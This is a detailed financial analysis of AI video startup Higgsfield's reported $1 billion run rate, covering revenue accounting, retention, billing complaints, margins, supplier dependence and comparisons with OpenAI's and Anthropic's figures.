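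Higgsfield is closer to the maintenance company. Customers buy credits from Higgsfield, which sets their price and decides how many each model requires. It returns the credits when a generation fails. The comparison is strongest for products such as Marketing Studio, where a customer asks for an ad and Higgsfield combines models, templates and editing tools to make one. It is also straightforward for Higgsfield's own models, which have no outside owner to pay.

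The case for gross reporting is weaker when a customer picks Veo by name, types a prompt and receives the model's output. Higgsfield adds little to that video, and if it pays for each generation only when a customer orders one, it has little risk of unsold capacity. SaaStr reports that about 40% of usage goes through the more elaborate tools, which leaves about 60% for simpler generation. An auditor could accept gross reporting for both, since Higgsfield sets the price and deals with the customer in each case. But the rule allows a company to be a principal for some services and an agent for others, so Higgsfield might instead report some sales gross and others net.

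Higgsfield has not published which treatment it uses. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what a gross run rate of $1 billion would become under different assumptions. The suppliers' shares are invented.

| Share of sales recorded net | Suppliers receive 40% of the price | Suppliers receive 70% of the price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 880 | 790 |
| 60% | 760 | 580 |
| All | 600 | 300 |

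### The dispute over OpenAI's figure

In October 2026 OpenAI's reported run rate fell by about $20 billion because of what Newcomer's *OpenAI Wanted Its Revenue Run-Rate to Match Anthropic’s. Cue the Chaos* describes as a mix-up between gross and net revenue. News outlets had reported in late September that the run rate was approaching $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors it was almost $50 billion, and AI stocks fell sharply on the news.

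The higher number came from an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Both companies sell some of their AI through partners such as cloud providers. Anthropic records the full price of those sales as revenue and the partner's cut as an expense. In an example from Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider and Anthropic records $100 in revenue. OpenAI's smaller figure leaves out at least the partner's cut.

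Accounts differ on who made the adjustment. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the company had indicated the higher number at an investor event. The Financial Times attributed the higher number to OpenAI's investors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*. The most detailed account is in the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026), which says investors had adjusted the figure upwards to $40 billion in August and the company later told them revenue had grown by more than 70%. Growth of 70% from $40 billion gives $68 billion, the number CNBC had reported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. So the $70 billion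 may have been an extrapolation from an adjusted figure rather than a sum of OpenAI's gross sales.

The gap is surprisingly large compared with Anthropic's. In 2025 Anthropic sold $2.16 billion through cloud partners and paid them about $351 million, or 16%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Recording those sales net would have cut its revenue of nearly $4.6 billion by about 8%, in line with the 6% to 10% that a source gave Axios. A cut from $70 billion to $50 billion is 29%. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, they would need to sell $125 billion of its services to explain the difference, far more than its total sales however they are counted.

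Either the partners keep a much larger share, or OpenAI's lower figure leaves out some partner sales entirely. Reuters reports that OpenAI excludes sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but Hindustan Times' *The AI boom is threatened by an epidemic of unreliable numbers* says OpenAI includes them after subtracting the partners' cut.

A 29% cut would reduce Higgsfield's $1 billion to about $710 million, and an 8% cut would reduce it to $920 million. Neither is a reliable estimate, because Anthropic makes the model and pays a partner to help sell it, while Higgsfield does the selling and pays the companies that make the models. Those companies have to cover the cost of computing each video, so their share of sales is likely to be well above 16%. If Higgsfield had to record most of its sales net of these payments, its run rate could fall by more than OpenAI's did.

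Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about whether to report revenue gross or net, depending on their contracts and the case they make to regulators. A rival that resells the same video models at the same prices could therefore report a much smaller run rate than Higgsfield while selling just as much. Comparing what each company has left after paying its suppliers would avoid the problem, because that amount is the same under both methods.

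## Comparing the run rate with a full year's revenue

Even if Higgsfield counted its four-week revenue correctly, its revenue for the year to September 2026 was far below $1 billion. The company has not published the full-year figure, but it has announced its run rate often enough to support an estimate of roughly $0.4 billion.

### Estimating the past twelve months

The quickest estimate assumes that sales grew by the same percentage every month. It needs only the final run rate, R, and the number of times sales multiplied over the year, G. Adding up the daily sales along that curve gives:

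Revenue over the year = R × (1 − 1/G) / ln G

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Mashrabov's forecast of $50 million in September 2025 is the company's only figure from that month, and Sacra's growth path gives nearly the same number. Going from $50 million to $1 billion is a 20-fold increase, so G is 20. The fraction is then 0.95 divided by 2.996, or 0.317, and the estimate is $317 million.

The result is low because growing 20-fold in a year means growing about 28% a month, and at that rate most of the year's sales come near the end. Six months before its run rate reached $1 billion, the company would have had a run rate of $224 million.

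This estimate depends heavily on the starting figure. The Next Web puts the run rate at about $20 million in August 2025. If it was still $20 million in September 2025, it grew 50-fold and the formula gives $251 million.

A better estimate uses the run rates reported during the year. The table below treats each one as the average for its month and estimates the missing months by assuming steady percentage growth between reported figures. July, for example, falls between $500 million in June and $700 million in August, so its run rate is the square root of 500 × 700, or $592 million. Dividing each run rate by 12 gives the month's revenue. The November figure is Sacra's estimate, as reported by Asplund, and the other reported figures come from Higgsfield or Mashrabov. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

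| Month | Run rate | Basis | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 71 | Interpolated | 5.9 |
| November | 100 | Reported | 8.3 |
| December | 200 | Reported | 16.7 |
| January 2026 | 229 | Interpolated | 19.1 |
| February | 262 | Interpolated | 21.8 |
| March | 300 | Reported, month uncertain | 25.0 |
| April | 356 | Interpolated | 29.6 |
| May | 422 | Interpolated | 35.1 |
| June | 500 | Reported | 41.7 |
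| July | 592 | Interpolated | 49.3 |
| August | 700 | Reported | 58.3 |
| September | 1,000 | Reported | 83.3 |
| **Twelve months** | | | **394** |

The full-year total is $394 million, with 59% coming from the last four months and 21% from September alone. Sacra estimates that Higgsfield took in only about $11 million before that, between May and September 2025, so the platform earned about $400 million in its first eighteen months.

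The starting figure has little effect on the total. Replacing $50 million with $20 million in September 2025 lowers October's revenue by about $2 million and changes nothing else. The date of the $300 million run rate matters a little more. The total rises to $406 million if Higgsfield reached that rate in February and falls to $382 million if it took until April.

The two methods differ by $77 million, slightly more than half of which is due to timing. The formula treats $1 billion as the pace on the last day of September, while the table treats it as the average for the month. The table's assumption is more accurate because Higgsfield announced the figure in late September using the previous four weeks, which puts the average nearer the middle of the month. The rest of the gap comes from uneven growth. Steady growth from $50 million would have produced a run rate of about $106 million in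 December, but Higgsfield reported $200 million, and the higher pace added revenue in the following months.

Both numbers are estimates, and any error in the announcements affects both. If Higgsfield overstated every run rate by 10%, the twelve-month estimate is also 10% too high. A change of definition partway through the year would be harder to correct for.

### What the next twelve months could bring

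The next table starts from average monthly sales of $83.3 million in September and applies a constant change from October onwards.

| Monthly change in sales | Run rate in September 2027 | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% growth | $1.80 billion | $1.39 billion |
| None | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 5% decline | $0.54 billion | $0.73 billion |

In the third case, the business loses almost half its monthly sales, but its annual revenue is 85% higher than the year before. Sales would have to fall by about 15% a month for revenue over the next twelve months to drop to the level of the last twelve. Strong annual growth in Higgsfield's accounts for 2027 would therefore not prove that the business was still growing.

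Revenue for calendar year 2026 will also be well below the announced $1 billion. The monthly estimates add up to about $363 million for January to September. If monthly sales then stayed flat through December, the year's total would be about $613 million. If they instead grew 5% a month, twelve-month revenue would first exceed $1 billion in the year to May 2027.

Sacra estimates that the run rate had reached $1.35 billion by the end of October. This is unconfirmed, but it would make the outlook considerably better. If that was the average pace for October, Higgsfield's revenue for the year to September 2027 would still be about $1.03 billion even if sales fell by 5% a month from November.

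The Next Web warns that a run rate makes a company growing this fast look better. The run rate is higher than the past year's revenue, but because it averages four weeks of sales, it slightly understates the current pace when sales are rising. At 40% growth a month, sales on the last day of a four-week period are about 36% higher than on the first, and the average is about 14% below the last day's pace. Such a company would report a $1 billion run rate when its latest daily sales were worth about $1.16 billion a year.

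Higgsfield's reported growth between August and September was about 29% a month. At that rate, its four-week average would have been about 11% below the pace on the last day, which puts that pace near $1.12 billion a year. When sales are falling, the four-week average is too high. For a business losing 20% of its sales each month, it is 11% above the latest pace.

The run rate's assumption of no growth is crude, but projecting the recent growth forward would be much worse. Higgsfield's run rate rose by 43% in about six weeks, and another year at that speed would take it to $22 billion.

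### Holiday advertising and year-on-year comparisons

AdExchanger's main objection to the calculation is that advertising is seasonal. Holiday advertising peaks in November and December, so annualising those months treats the busiest part of the year as normal. AdExchanger says comparing one Halloween with the previous one is more useful than comparing October with September.

For example, a business with sales of $1 billion a year and no underlying growth might sell 30% more in November and December than in each of the other ten months. Its sales would be about $79 million in an ordinary month and $103 million in each holiday month. Annualising November would give $1.24 billion, 24% too high, while annualising an ordinary month would give $952 million, 5% too low.

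Higgsfield's September figure covers roughly late August to late September, before the peak AdExchanger describes. The objection would apply much more strongly to a run rate based on any four weeks between October and December, and it applies to some extent to Sacra's October estimate.

September may include some holiday demand, however. Advertisers make their ads before running them, so orders for AI video could peak earlier than spending on ad space. But AI makes production fast enough to leave until late, and some customers now produce ads continuously. According to The Next Web, Mashrabov says brands including Dollar Shave Club have been building systems since May that make several marketing videos a day. Such customers' orders should vary less over the year than those of an agency preparing one large Christmas campaign, though they might still make more videos in November than in February.

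Higgsfield's only previous holiday season on the new platform doesn't clearly show whether holiday orders inflate the run rate. The run rate doubled to $200 million in about two months at the end of 2025, then took between two and four months to reach $300 million. This sharp slowdown after December is consistent with holiday orders having inflated that month's figure. But sales did not visibly fall in January, when Sacra estimated a run rate of $230 million, although growth was so fast that it could have hidden a seasonal drop.

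Comparing September 2026 with September 2025 would remove the seasonal effect, but it would be of little use for a product that was only six months old at the earlier date. Growth would be roughly 20-fold, mainly because Higgsfield was tiny a year before. The comparison would also be slow to reveal a problem. If the run rate had stopped growing at $500 million in June, September's sales would still have been ten times those of a year earlier. If sales stay flat from September 2026 onwards, the year-on-year comparison will still show fivefold growth in December and a doubling the following June.

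Quarterly revenue would be a reasonable compromise for now. By the monthly estimates above, Higgsfield earned about $191 million between July and September, 79% more than in the previous three months. Multiplying the latest quarter by four gives $764 million. That figure lags when revenue is growing rapidly, but comparing it with the next quarter's would show whether sales were still rising. Year-on-year comparisons will become more useful in early 2027, when Higgsfield can compare two holiday seasons on the platform.

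### A test against Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published run rates for more than a year before disclosing its revenue in its S-1. Its formula is close to Higgsfield's September formula, so readers can use the filing to check what a run rate indicates about sales and how well the two estimating methods work.

Anthropic's S-1 reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, breaks the nine-month 2026 total down by quarter. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $2.55 billion for that year's first nine months, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter.

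The run rates come from several places:

- Anthropic announced that it had reached $5 billion by August 2025, up from $1 billion at the start of that year, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* reports.
- It confirmed to Reuters that it was approaching $7 billion in October, according to Inc. Russia.
- Willison (2026) quotes company announcements of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026, more than $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion in May.
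- The $65 billion figure for the end of July is from Bloomberg, by way of Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).
- NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives $71 billion for the end of September.

The table compares these run rates with the revenue in each quarter, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run rates from the same quarter |
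|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1.38 | 5.5 | 5 in August |
| October–December 2025 | 2.04 | 8.2 | Almost 7 in October, 9 at the end of December |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 18.9 | 14 in February |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 46.2 | 30 in early April, 47 in May |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 67.8 | 65 at the end of July, 71 at the end of September |

Anthropic's run rates fit its accounts well. Its July run rate of $65 billion works out to $16.25 billion a quarter, and actual third-quarter revenue was 4% higher. The run rates used a definition of sales consistent with the revenue the company later reported.

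Anthropic's $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 was almost twice the revenue it had earned that year. It was also far too low as a forecast, because the company earned 3.7 times the $9 billion in the next nine months.

The smooth-growth formula also underestimates Anthropic's revenue. For 2025, when the run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion, the formula gives $3.64 billion, 21% less than Anthropic earned. For the year to September 2026, when the run rate grew from about $7 billion to $71 billion, it gives $27.6 billion, 22% less than the actual $35.3 billion. That actual figure is consistent with the $35 billion in the filing that the blogger Zvi cites. In both periods, much of the growth came early, as it did at Higgsfield.

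Month-by-month interpolation is much more accurate than assuming smooth growth. Applying the rule from the Higgsfield table to Anthropic's run rates gives $33.8 billion for the year to September 2026, only 4% below the actual figure. If the smooth-growth estimate of $317 million for Higgsfield is too low by the same proportion as Anthropic's, the corrected figure is about $400 million, close to the interpolated $394 million. The match may be partly luck, but it is a reason to prefer the interpolated estimate.

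None of this shows that Higgsfield will earn $1 billion over the next year. A run rate assumes that sales will stay level, so it will be too low for any company whose sales then rise. Anthropic is also a biased test case. Its accounts are public because it was preparing to sell shares, which companies usually do when business is going well. A fair test of run rates as forecasts would have to include startups whose sales collapsed after they announced a $1 billion run rate, but those startups would be much less likely to publish their accounts.

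Anthropic's revenue matched its run rates, but that doesn't verify Higgsfield's accounting. Two companies can both multiply four weeks of sales by 13 but count different sales. Their customers differ too, since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and software developers, while Higgsfield depends on advertising budgets.

Even Anthropic's growth has become less predictable. Its revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Nolan (2026) also reported this slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anyone who expected the second quarter's growth rate to continue would have forecast third-quarter revenue of about $28 billion, but it was $17 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* treats it as an open question whether rapid growth will continue or demand for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's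 programming tool, is nearing saturation.

### The $5.4 billion valuation as a multiple of sales

Investors often compare young companies by dividing each company's valuation by its revenue. For Higgsfield, the result depends mostly on which measure of revenue they use.

| Measure of sales | Amount | $5.4 billion divided by that amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 run rate | $1 billion | 5.4 |
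| August 2026 run rate | $700 million | 7.7 |
| Revenue in the year to September, interpolated | $394 million | 13.7 |
| Revenue in the year to September, smooth growth | $317 million | 17.0 |

The Next Web used the August run rate and described the resulting multiple, which was below eight, as restrained by the standards of AI valuations in 2026. August is the right month because the round closed then. The multiple of 5.4 combines August's valuation with September's sales, and there is no evidence that any investor bought shares at that multiple. Higgsfield did not disclose a valuation when it raised more money in October.

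Being equally careful with dates here raises the multiple of past revenue that investors paid from 13.7 to about 17. By the monthly estimates, Higgsfield earned about $315 million in the year to August.

The August multiple may also look low partly because of how long the deal took. *AI video startup Higgsfield eyes a $5bn valuation* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 1 July that the company was negotiating at $5 billion after its run rate had reached $500 million, a multiple of 10. By the time the round closed, the valuation had risen by 8% and the run rate by 40%. If the investors had largely agreed on the price in early summer, they were willing to pay closer to 10 times the run rate than eight. But they may have expected the growth and allowed for it in the price.

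In January, Higgsfield's valuation of $1.3 billion was 6.5 times its run rate of $200 million. Asplund calculated a multiple of about 5.7 using Sacra's higher estimate of $230 million. The rough quadrupling of Higgsfield's valuation by August therefore came mainly from sales growth, and less from investors paying more for each dollar of sales.

In November, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to NDTV Profit. That is roughly 12 times its $81 billion run rate and 28 times its revenue in the year to September. Higgsfield looks cheaper on both measures, perhaps partly because it has to pass on so much of its revenue to the companies that own the video models.

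For someone buying shares, future revenue matters more than either measure of past revenue. In the scenarios above, $5.4 billion is 3.9 times the next year's revenue if sales grow by 5% a month and 7.4 times if they shrink by 5% a month. Which scenario is closer depends largely on how many customers stay and keep spending.

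## Judging whether the revenue will last and what it costs to earn

Higgsfield's first consumer app reached 1 million users in two months, but Mashrabov said "retention was challenging" in an interview quoted in Sacra's *Orchestrating AI Video for Marketers*. The current platform does much better by his account, with net revenue retention of more than 300%.

### Testing the 300% retention figure

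Net revenue retention is what a group of customers pays now divided by what the same group paid a year ago, counting those who left as zero. Customers who joined during the year don't count. Suppose ten agencies each paid $1,000 a month a year ago, or $10,000 together. Six have since left, three still pay $1,000, and one now pays $27,000. The group now pays $30,000 a month, so its retention is 300%, even though more than half of the customers have left.

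That exclusion matters a great deal for Higgsfield because most of its run rate appears to come from customers who joined within the past year. If its run rate was $50 million in September 2025 and retention was 300%, customers from that time would account for $150 million a year later, and newer customers for the other $850 million or so of the $1 billion. If the starting figure was $20 million, newer customers would account for $940 million at the same retention. Even with 500% retention on $50 million, older customers would bring in only $250 million. Nobody can know the newer customers' twelve-month retention yet, because they haven't been customers that long.

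Even among the older customers, the 300% covers only the company's business segment, according to ClawBeat. If businesses made up a quarter of the $50 million, their spending would have grown from $12.5 million to $37.5 million a year, less than 4% of the current run rate. If agencies supplied 70% of revenue from the start, the group's spending would have grown from $35 million to $105 million, about a tenth of the current run rate.

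Higgsfield has not explained which customers belong to the segment. It must include businesses on ordinary plans, because the team and enterprise plans launched in November 2025 and nobody had been on one for a year when Mashrabov gave the figure in October. The company therefore has to decide which subscribers on ordinary plans count as businesses. Sorting customers by what they buy today would push the figure up, because a freelancer who grew into a large account would count as a business, while one who left after a month might not.

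ClawBeat also calls it "month-12" retention, which could mean the company compares a customer's spending in its twelfth month with its spending in the first. Many customers start with a small trial purchase. An agency that began on a $75 plan and now spends $225 a month has reached 300% without becoming a large customer.

Forbes' *Racist Videos And Payment Problems* (2026) reported that Higgsfield had 300,000 paying users in February, when its run rate had just passed $300 million. That is about $1,000 a year per user, the same as in September, so growth between those dates seems to have come from adding subscribers. A few older business accounts could still have tripled their spending while many small new customers held the average down.

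Fast growth can also hide a lot of cancellations. If a tenth of subscribers had cancelled every month from February to September, Higgsfield would have lost more than 400,000 subscribers, but it could still have reached 1 million by signing up about 1.1 million new ones. The company has not published a cancellation rate, so outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened.

### On-demand credits and agencies

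Sacra reports that subscriptions fell from more than 90% of revenue to just over 60%, though subscription revenue grew in dollars. If the 90% share dates from the end of 2025, when the run rate was $200 million, annualized subscription revenue rose from about $180 million to $600 million, and revenue from on-demand credits rose from about $20 million to $400 million. Credits would then account for nearly half of the growth since December.

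About 40% of revenue comes from annual plans, according to SaaStr's *500M ARR 60 Engineers Cash Flow Positive*. If that share still held in September, monthly plans brought in the remaining 20%. Only about $400 million of the $1 billion would then have come from customers committed for more than a month, and the other $600 million could disappear within weeks.

Customers can stop buying credits without cancelling anything, and some projects end abruptly. Higgsfield made *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film, in 14 days for less than $500,000, according to *Alex Mashrabov (Higgsfield)* (2026) on the French business site Journal du Net. If a customer made a similar film and spent $300,000 on credits within one four-week window, it would add $3.9 million to the run rate and might then buy nothing for months.

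On the other hand, people mostly buy extra credits after using up those in their plan, so these purchases reflect work they are doing, whereas a subscription can run for months after the customer loses interest. Mashrabov's "snowball effect", in which successful ads lead to more spending, is also plausible, because online advertisers can measure whether an ad sells and have little reason to stop buying ads that do. But the return may shrink as competitors fill the same feeds with similar videos. Advertisers could also buy more videos but spend less if the price per video falls.

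The price per generation seems to have risen so far. Forbes reported in February that users made 4.5 million video clips a day, or about 135 million a month. In October, Higgsfield reported 150 million generations a month. If the two counts are comparable, activity grew by only 11% while revenue more than tripled, and revenue per generation rose from about 19 cents to at least 56 cents. Longer clips, higher resolutions and fewer free generations would explain some of the increase. The comparison is rough, and the October total may include images that the February count left out, in which case customers might be making fewer videos than in February. Revenue that depends on a higher price per generation is more exposed to a cheaper rival than revenue that comes from more use.

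SaaStr's figure of 70% of revenue from agencies is uncertain, because the company, including Mashrabov in his interview with Journal du Net, has used the same percentage for commercial projects' share of activity. The Next Web's *AI video startup Higgsfield is in talks to raise* (2026) attributes roughly 70% of activity to enterprise customers. Commercial projects can include a freelancer's ad for a local café, which involves neither an agency nor an enterprise, so SaaStr and The Next Web may have narrowed the original claim. A year earlier, TBPN Digest's *Alex Mashrabov raises $50M for Higgsfield AI* (2025) had named Fortune 500 companies as the main source of revenue, which is hard to reconcile with SaaStr's report that agencies provided most of it from early on.

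If agencies do bring in most of the revenue, it should be somewhat steadier, because an agency with many clients can lose one campaign and still need the tool. Mashrabov described two typical kinds of user to Journal du Net: mid-sized creative teams that work together remotely, and social media managers who need new posts and ads every day. Both have work all year. But SaaStr also reports that creative agencies have been struggling, and that the larger ones make their money from media consulting and buying ad space. A large agency could therefore replace Higgsfield without affecting its main business.

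### Complaints, marketing and the X suspension

Many complaints about Higgsfield concern plans sold as "unlimited". No Film School's *Higgsfield AI Gets Its X Account Suspended* describes users who found limits on these plans, and others who said they paid more per generation than if they had subscribed to each model separately. Higgsfield (2026) says in its reply to billing complaints that unlimited use applies only to certain models or to set periods, such as seven days. MindStudio's *Higgsfield subscription cancellation complaints*, a blog post from another AI software vendor, adds that unlimited use runs in a slower queue and that Higgsfield may throttle use it considers excessive.

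Outside the unlimited offers, credits can run out fast. A five-second high-definition clip made with Seedance 2.0 can cost 45 credits, according to Higgsfield, so the Starter plan's 200 monthly credits pay for four clips, or 20 seconds of video. Small allowances encourage customers to buy more credits, which raises the run rate now, but customers who expected more may leave.

The other common complaint is about annual billing. Higgsfield attributes most surprise charges to customers who misread the discounted price, but its page *Why Is Higgsfield Called Shady?* acknowledges that people who meant to buy one month often report being charged for a whole year and having difficulty getting a refund or canceling. MindStudio considers most of the individual terms normal for subscription software. It attributes the criticism to the combination of terms and to a cancellation process that several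 users say didn't work the first time.

A customer who bought an annual plan by mistake stays in the run rate until the year ends. If such customers accounted for a tenth of annual-plan revenue, about $40 million of the $1 billion would be at risk at the first renewal. Plans renew automatically and renewals are not refundable, so some of these customers would forget to cancel and have to pay for a second year. A good renewal rate would therefore overstate how satisfied customers are.

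Most of these renewals are still to come. If sales of annual plans grew by 20% a month, about three-quarters of September's annual-plan revenue came from plans sold since April 2026. Those plans first come up for renewal between April and September 2027.

Higgsfield's most public trouble came around 9 February 2026, when X suspended its main account, which had almost 200,000 followers. X gave no reason, according to PiunikaWeb's *Higgsfield AI CEO speaks up after X account suspension negative PR* (2026). Higgsfield had been paying creators between a few hundred and several thousand dollars a post, and PiunikaWeb suggests that X may have seen the many similar videos as manipulation. TBPN Digest's *Higgsfield accused of fake AI demos, racist deepfakes, and copyright violations* (2026) instead links the suspension to Higgsfield Earn, a programme that paid users based on their clips' engagement.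 Both explanations are guesses. Some creators complained that Higgsfield had paid them very little or nothing, while others said it had paid them for every job.

Forbes published its investigation a few days later. Higgsfield had offered Tim Soret, a video game director, $200 to promote a new motion-graphics tool with a clip from its marketing kit. Soret noticed that the clips lacked the usual quirks of AI video. Forbes found that some clips appeared to be templates from the stock site Envato with Higgsfield's logo added. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Forbes also found that the company had distributed deepfakes of celebrities and racist videos featuring well-known cartoon characters.

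Mahi de Silva, the co-founder and chief strategy officer, told Forbes that an employee had made the kit for "ideation purposes" and that creators had received it by accident. He also said the company pushes the envelope because controversial content gets attention. Mashrabov admitted mistakes in a statement on X and promised a more disciplined operation. He added that Higgsfield Earn had paid more than $800,000 to over 10,000 creators in three weeks, or about $80 each. At that pace the programme would cost about $14 million a year, less than 5% of the run rate at the time.

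In March, Higgsfield launched a tool that checks team customers' videos for resemblance to known characters, celebrities and brand logos. In the company's own test, the tool was 86.6% accurate on video, with 13.3% false positives. Sacra regards harmful content as a separate problem that could still hurt sales to large companies.

The run rate still grew from $300 million in early February to more than $1 billion in September. Higgsfield has published no renewal or complaint rates, so it is unknown whether any of this made more customers leave. Those rates would also not include any brands that decided against signing up after reading the Forbes article.

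### Gross margin and cash flow

Higgsfield's gross margin reportedly turned positive only in early 2026, and the company has not published a percentage. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, which for Higgsfield are mainly computing and fees to model suppliers. If the report is right, the sales behind the $200 million run rate at the end of 2025 cost more to deliver than they brought in.

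The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much of $1 billion in sales would remain at three margins. The last two columns assume that customers keep buying the same amount.

| Gross margin | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross profit if direct costs rise 10% | Gross profit if Higgsfield cuts prices 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 200 | 120 | 100 |
| 40% | 600 | 400 | 340 | 300 |
| 75% | 250 | 750 | 725 | 650 |

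Established software companies commonly have gross margins of 75%. At a 20% margin, the same sales would produce just over a quarter as much gross profit, and a 10% price cut would halve that profit. August's valuation of $5.4 billion would be about 7 times gross profit at a 75% margin and 27 times at 20%. Higgsfield's margin probably differs between products. SaaStr describes running other companies' models at a markup as the lower-margin part of the business and the more elaborate marketing and film tools as the upsell.

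Free use makes the margin harder to judge. New users get a 24-hour trial with unlimited generation on more than 20 models, and Higgsfield has to pay for the computing. It reported more than 32 million users in September and more than 40 million by late October. If each of those roughly 8 million new users consumed $1 of computing, the trials would have cost about $8 million, or about a tenth of a month's revenue. A company that records this cost as a marketing expense will report a higher gross margin than one that records it as a direct cost.

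Gross profit also has to pay for staff, research and marketing. ClawBeat reports that Higgsfield's team of nearly 400 people spends more than $4 million a month on AI models. That is about $48 million a year, which would be 24% of gross profit at a 20% margin and 6% at a 75% margin.

SaaStr and Sacra give conflicting accounts of Higgsfield's cash flow. SaaStr described the company as cash-flow positive when its run rate passed $500 million in June. Sacra reports that in September the company said it had reached break-even over the previous couple of months, which suggests it was still spending more than it took in before about July. June may have been one good month, or the two statements may use different measures. Neither outlet gives an amount.

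Breaking even on cash would not make Higgsfield profitable, because annual customers pay before they receive the service. If sales of annual plans grew by 20% a month, the company would have collected about $75 million for them in September but earned only $33 million of annual-plan revenue. Higgsfield could spend the extra $42 million immediately, but it would still have to generate the videos those customers had paid for. It could therefore break even on cash while its accounts showed a loss of about $42 million a month. If annual-plan sales then stopped growing, the monthly gap between cash collected and revenue earned would shrink to zero over the following year.

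### Suppliers that also compete

Higgsfield depends most visibly on ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Higgsfield's flagship product, Cinema Studio 4.0, runs on ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 model. ByteDance also offers Seedance through its own app, Dreamina, and its Pippit tool turns product links into ads much as Higgsfield's Marketing Studio does. Google is in a similar position, with its Veo model and its own video workspace, Flow. Either company could raise its prices, keep its newest model to itself for a few months, or sell directly to Higgsfield's customers for less.

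Higgsfield has already lost one important supplier. In February it was the largest customer of OpenAI's Sora 2 video model, by both spending and usage, according to Forbes. OpenAI has since closed Sora anyway. Higgsfield's run rate has still more than tripled since February, and Sacra's current profile lists Seedance, Kling and Veo as the company's video models. Customers evidently accepted the alternatives, which is good evidence for selling many models instead of one. Higgsfield would find it harder to cope if a supplier kept its model running but reserved the best version for its own app. Each closure also leaves Higgsfield with fewer suppliers to bargain with.

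Mashrabov answers that the models are becoming harder to use. He told Journal du Net that the average prompt for *Hell Grind* was more than 3,000 words long, and that a marketing manager who wants a 40-second ad has no time to learn to write like that. Higgsfield's tools hide this complexity, which is a good reason for customers to pay a markup today. That reason becomes weaker if the next models work well with short prompts, or if Google and ByteDance build equally simple tools.

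Higgsfield also runs some of its work on its own chips, which makes it less dependent on the model makers but adds costs that don't fall when customers buy less. Suppose it has $1 billion in sales at a 40% gross margin, and $200 million of its $600 million in direct costs is the fixed cost of those chips. If sales drop by 20%, the other direct costs fall from $400 million to $320 million, but the chips still cost $200 million. Gross profit therefore falls by 30%, from $400 million to $280 million.

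## Looking for evidence from outside the company

No outsider appears to have published a figure that confirms Higgsfield's $1 billion. The most independent evidence comes from finance companies that can see what their business clients buy, but they publish shares and growth in customer numbers, not dollar amounts. Higgsfield's investors have probably seen dollar amounts, but they own part of the company and have not said what they saw. Sacra's estimates are less independent than they look because they rely on Higgsfield's announcements, and the company's own statements are the weakest support for the figure.

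### Two company figures that agree

The subscriber count in Profit.kz and the interview in SaaStr both imply average spending of about $1,000 a year per subscriber, but both rely on company figures. Their agreement is weak evidence for the run rate because the company may have calculated the average by dividing the run rate by the number of subscribers. Dividing the $300 million run rate at the time of the interview by the 300,000 paying users Forbes had reported also gives $1,000. If the company does calculate its average this way, any error in revenue carries over into it. Suppose Higgsfield had mistakenly doubled a true run rate of $500 million. The average would come out at $1,000 instead of $500, and the two figures would still match.

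The check is more useful for working out what else must be true if the $1 billion figure is right. If 900,000 subscribers paid an average of $300 a year, they would bring in $270 million, and the other 100,000 would have to pay about $7,300 each. That is plausible for agencies and marketing teams, but Higgsfield has not published how spending varies between customers. A company that handles payments from Higgsfield's customers could test whether spending is split this way.

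### Spending data from Ramp

Ramp provides corporate cards and pays invoices for US businesses, so it can see which software they buy. Its software vendor directory page, *Higgsfield AI*, ranks Higgsfield second among image and video AI tools. In August 2026, 30% of the Ramp customers that paid for any such tool paid for Higgsfield, up 25 percentage points in a year.

The table sets Ramp's figures for three sizes of business beside the run rates Higgsfield gave for the same months.

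| Month | Small and medium-sized | Mid-market | Enterprise | Higgsfield's run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7% | 8% | 6% | About $50 million (forecast) |
| December 2025 | 12% | 11% | 7% | $200 million |
| March 2026 | 18% | 16% | 19% | $300 million (month uncertain) |
| June 2026 | 28% | 24% | 27% | $500 million |

Between December and June, Higgsfield's share of buyers rose 2.2-fold to 3.9-fold, depending on the size of business, and its run rate rose 2.5-fold. This is outside evidence that the company was growing fast, especially among large businesses. The shares and the run rate match much less closely in late 2025, when the run rate quadrupled but none of the three shares doubled. The gap may be because more businesses were buying such tools, existing customers were spending more, or the growth came from customers outside Ramp's data.

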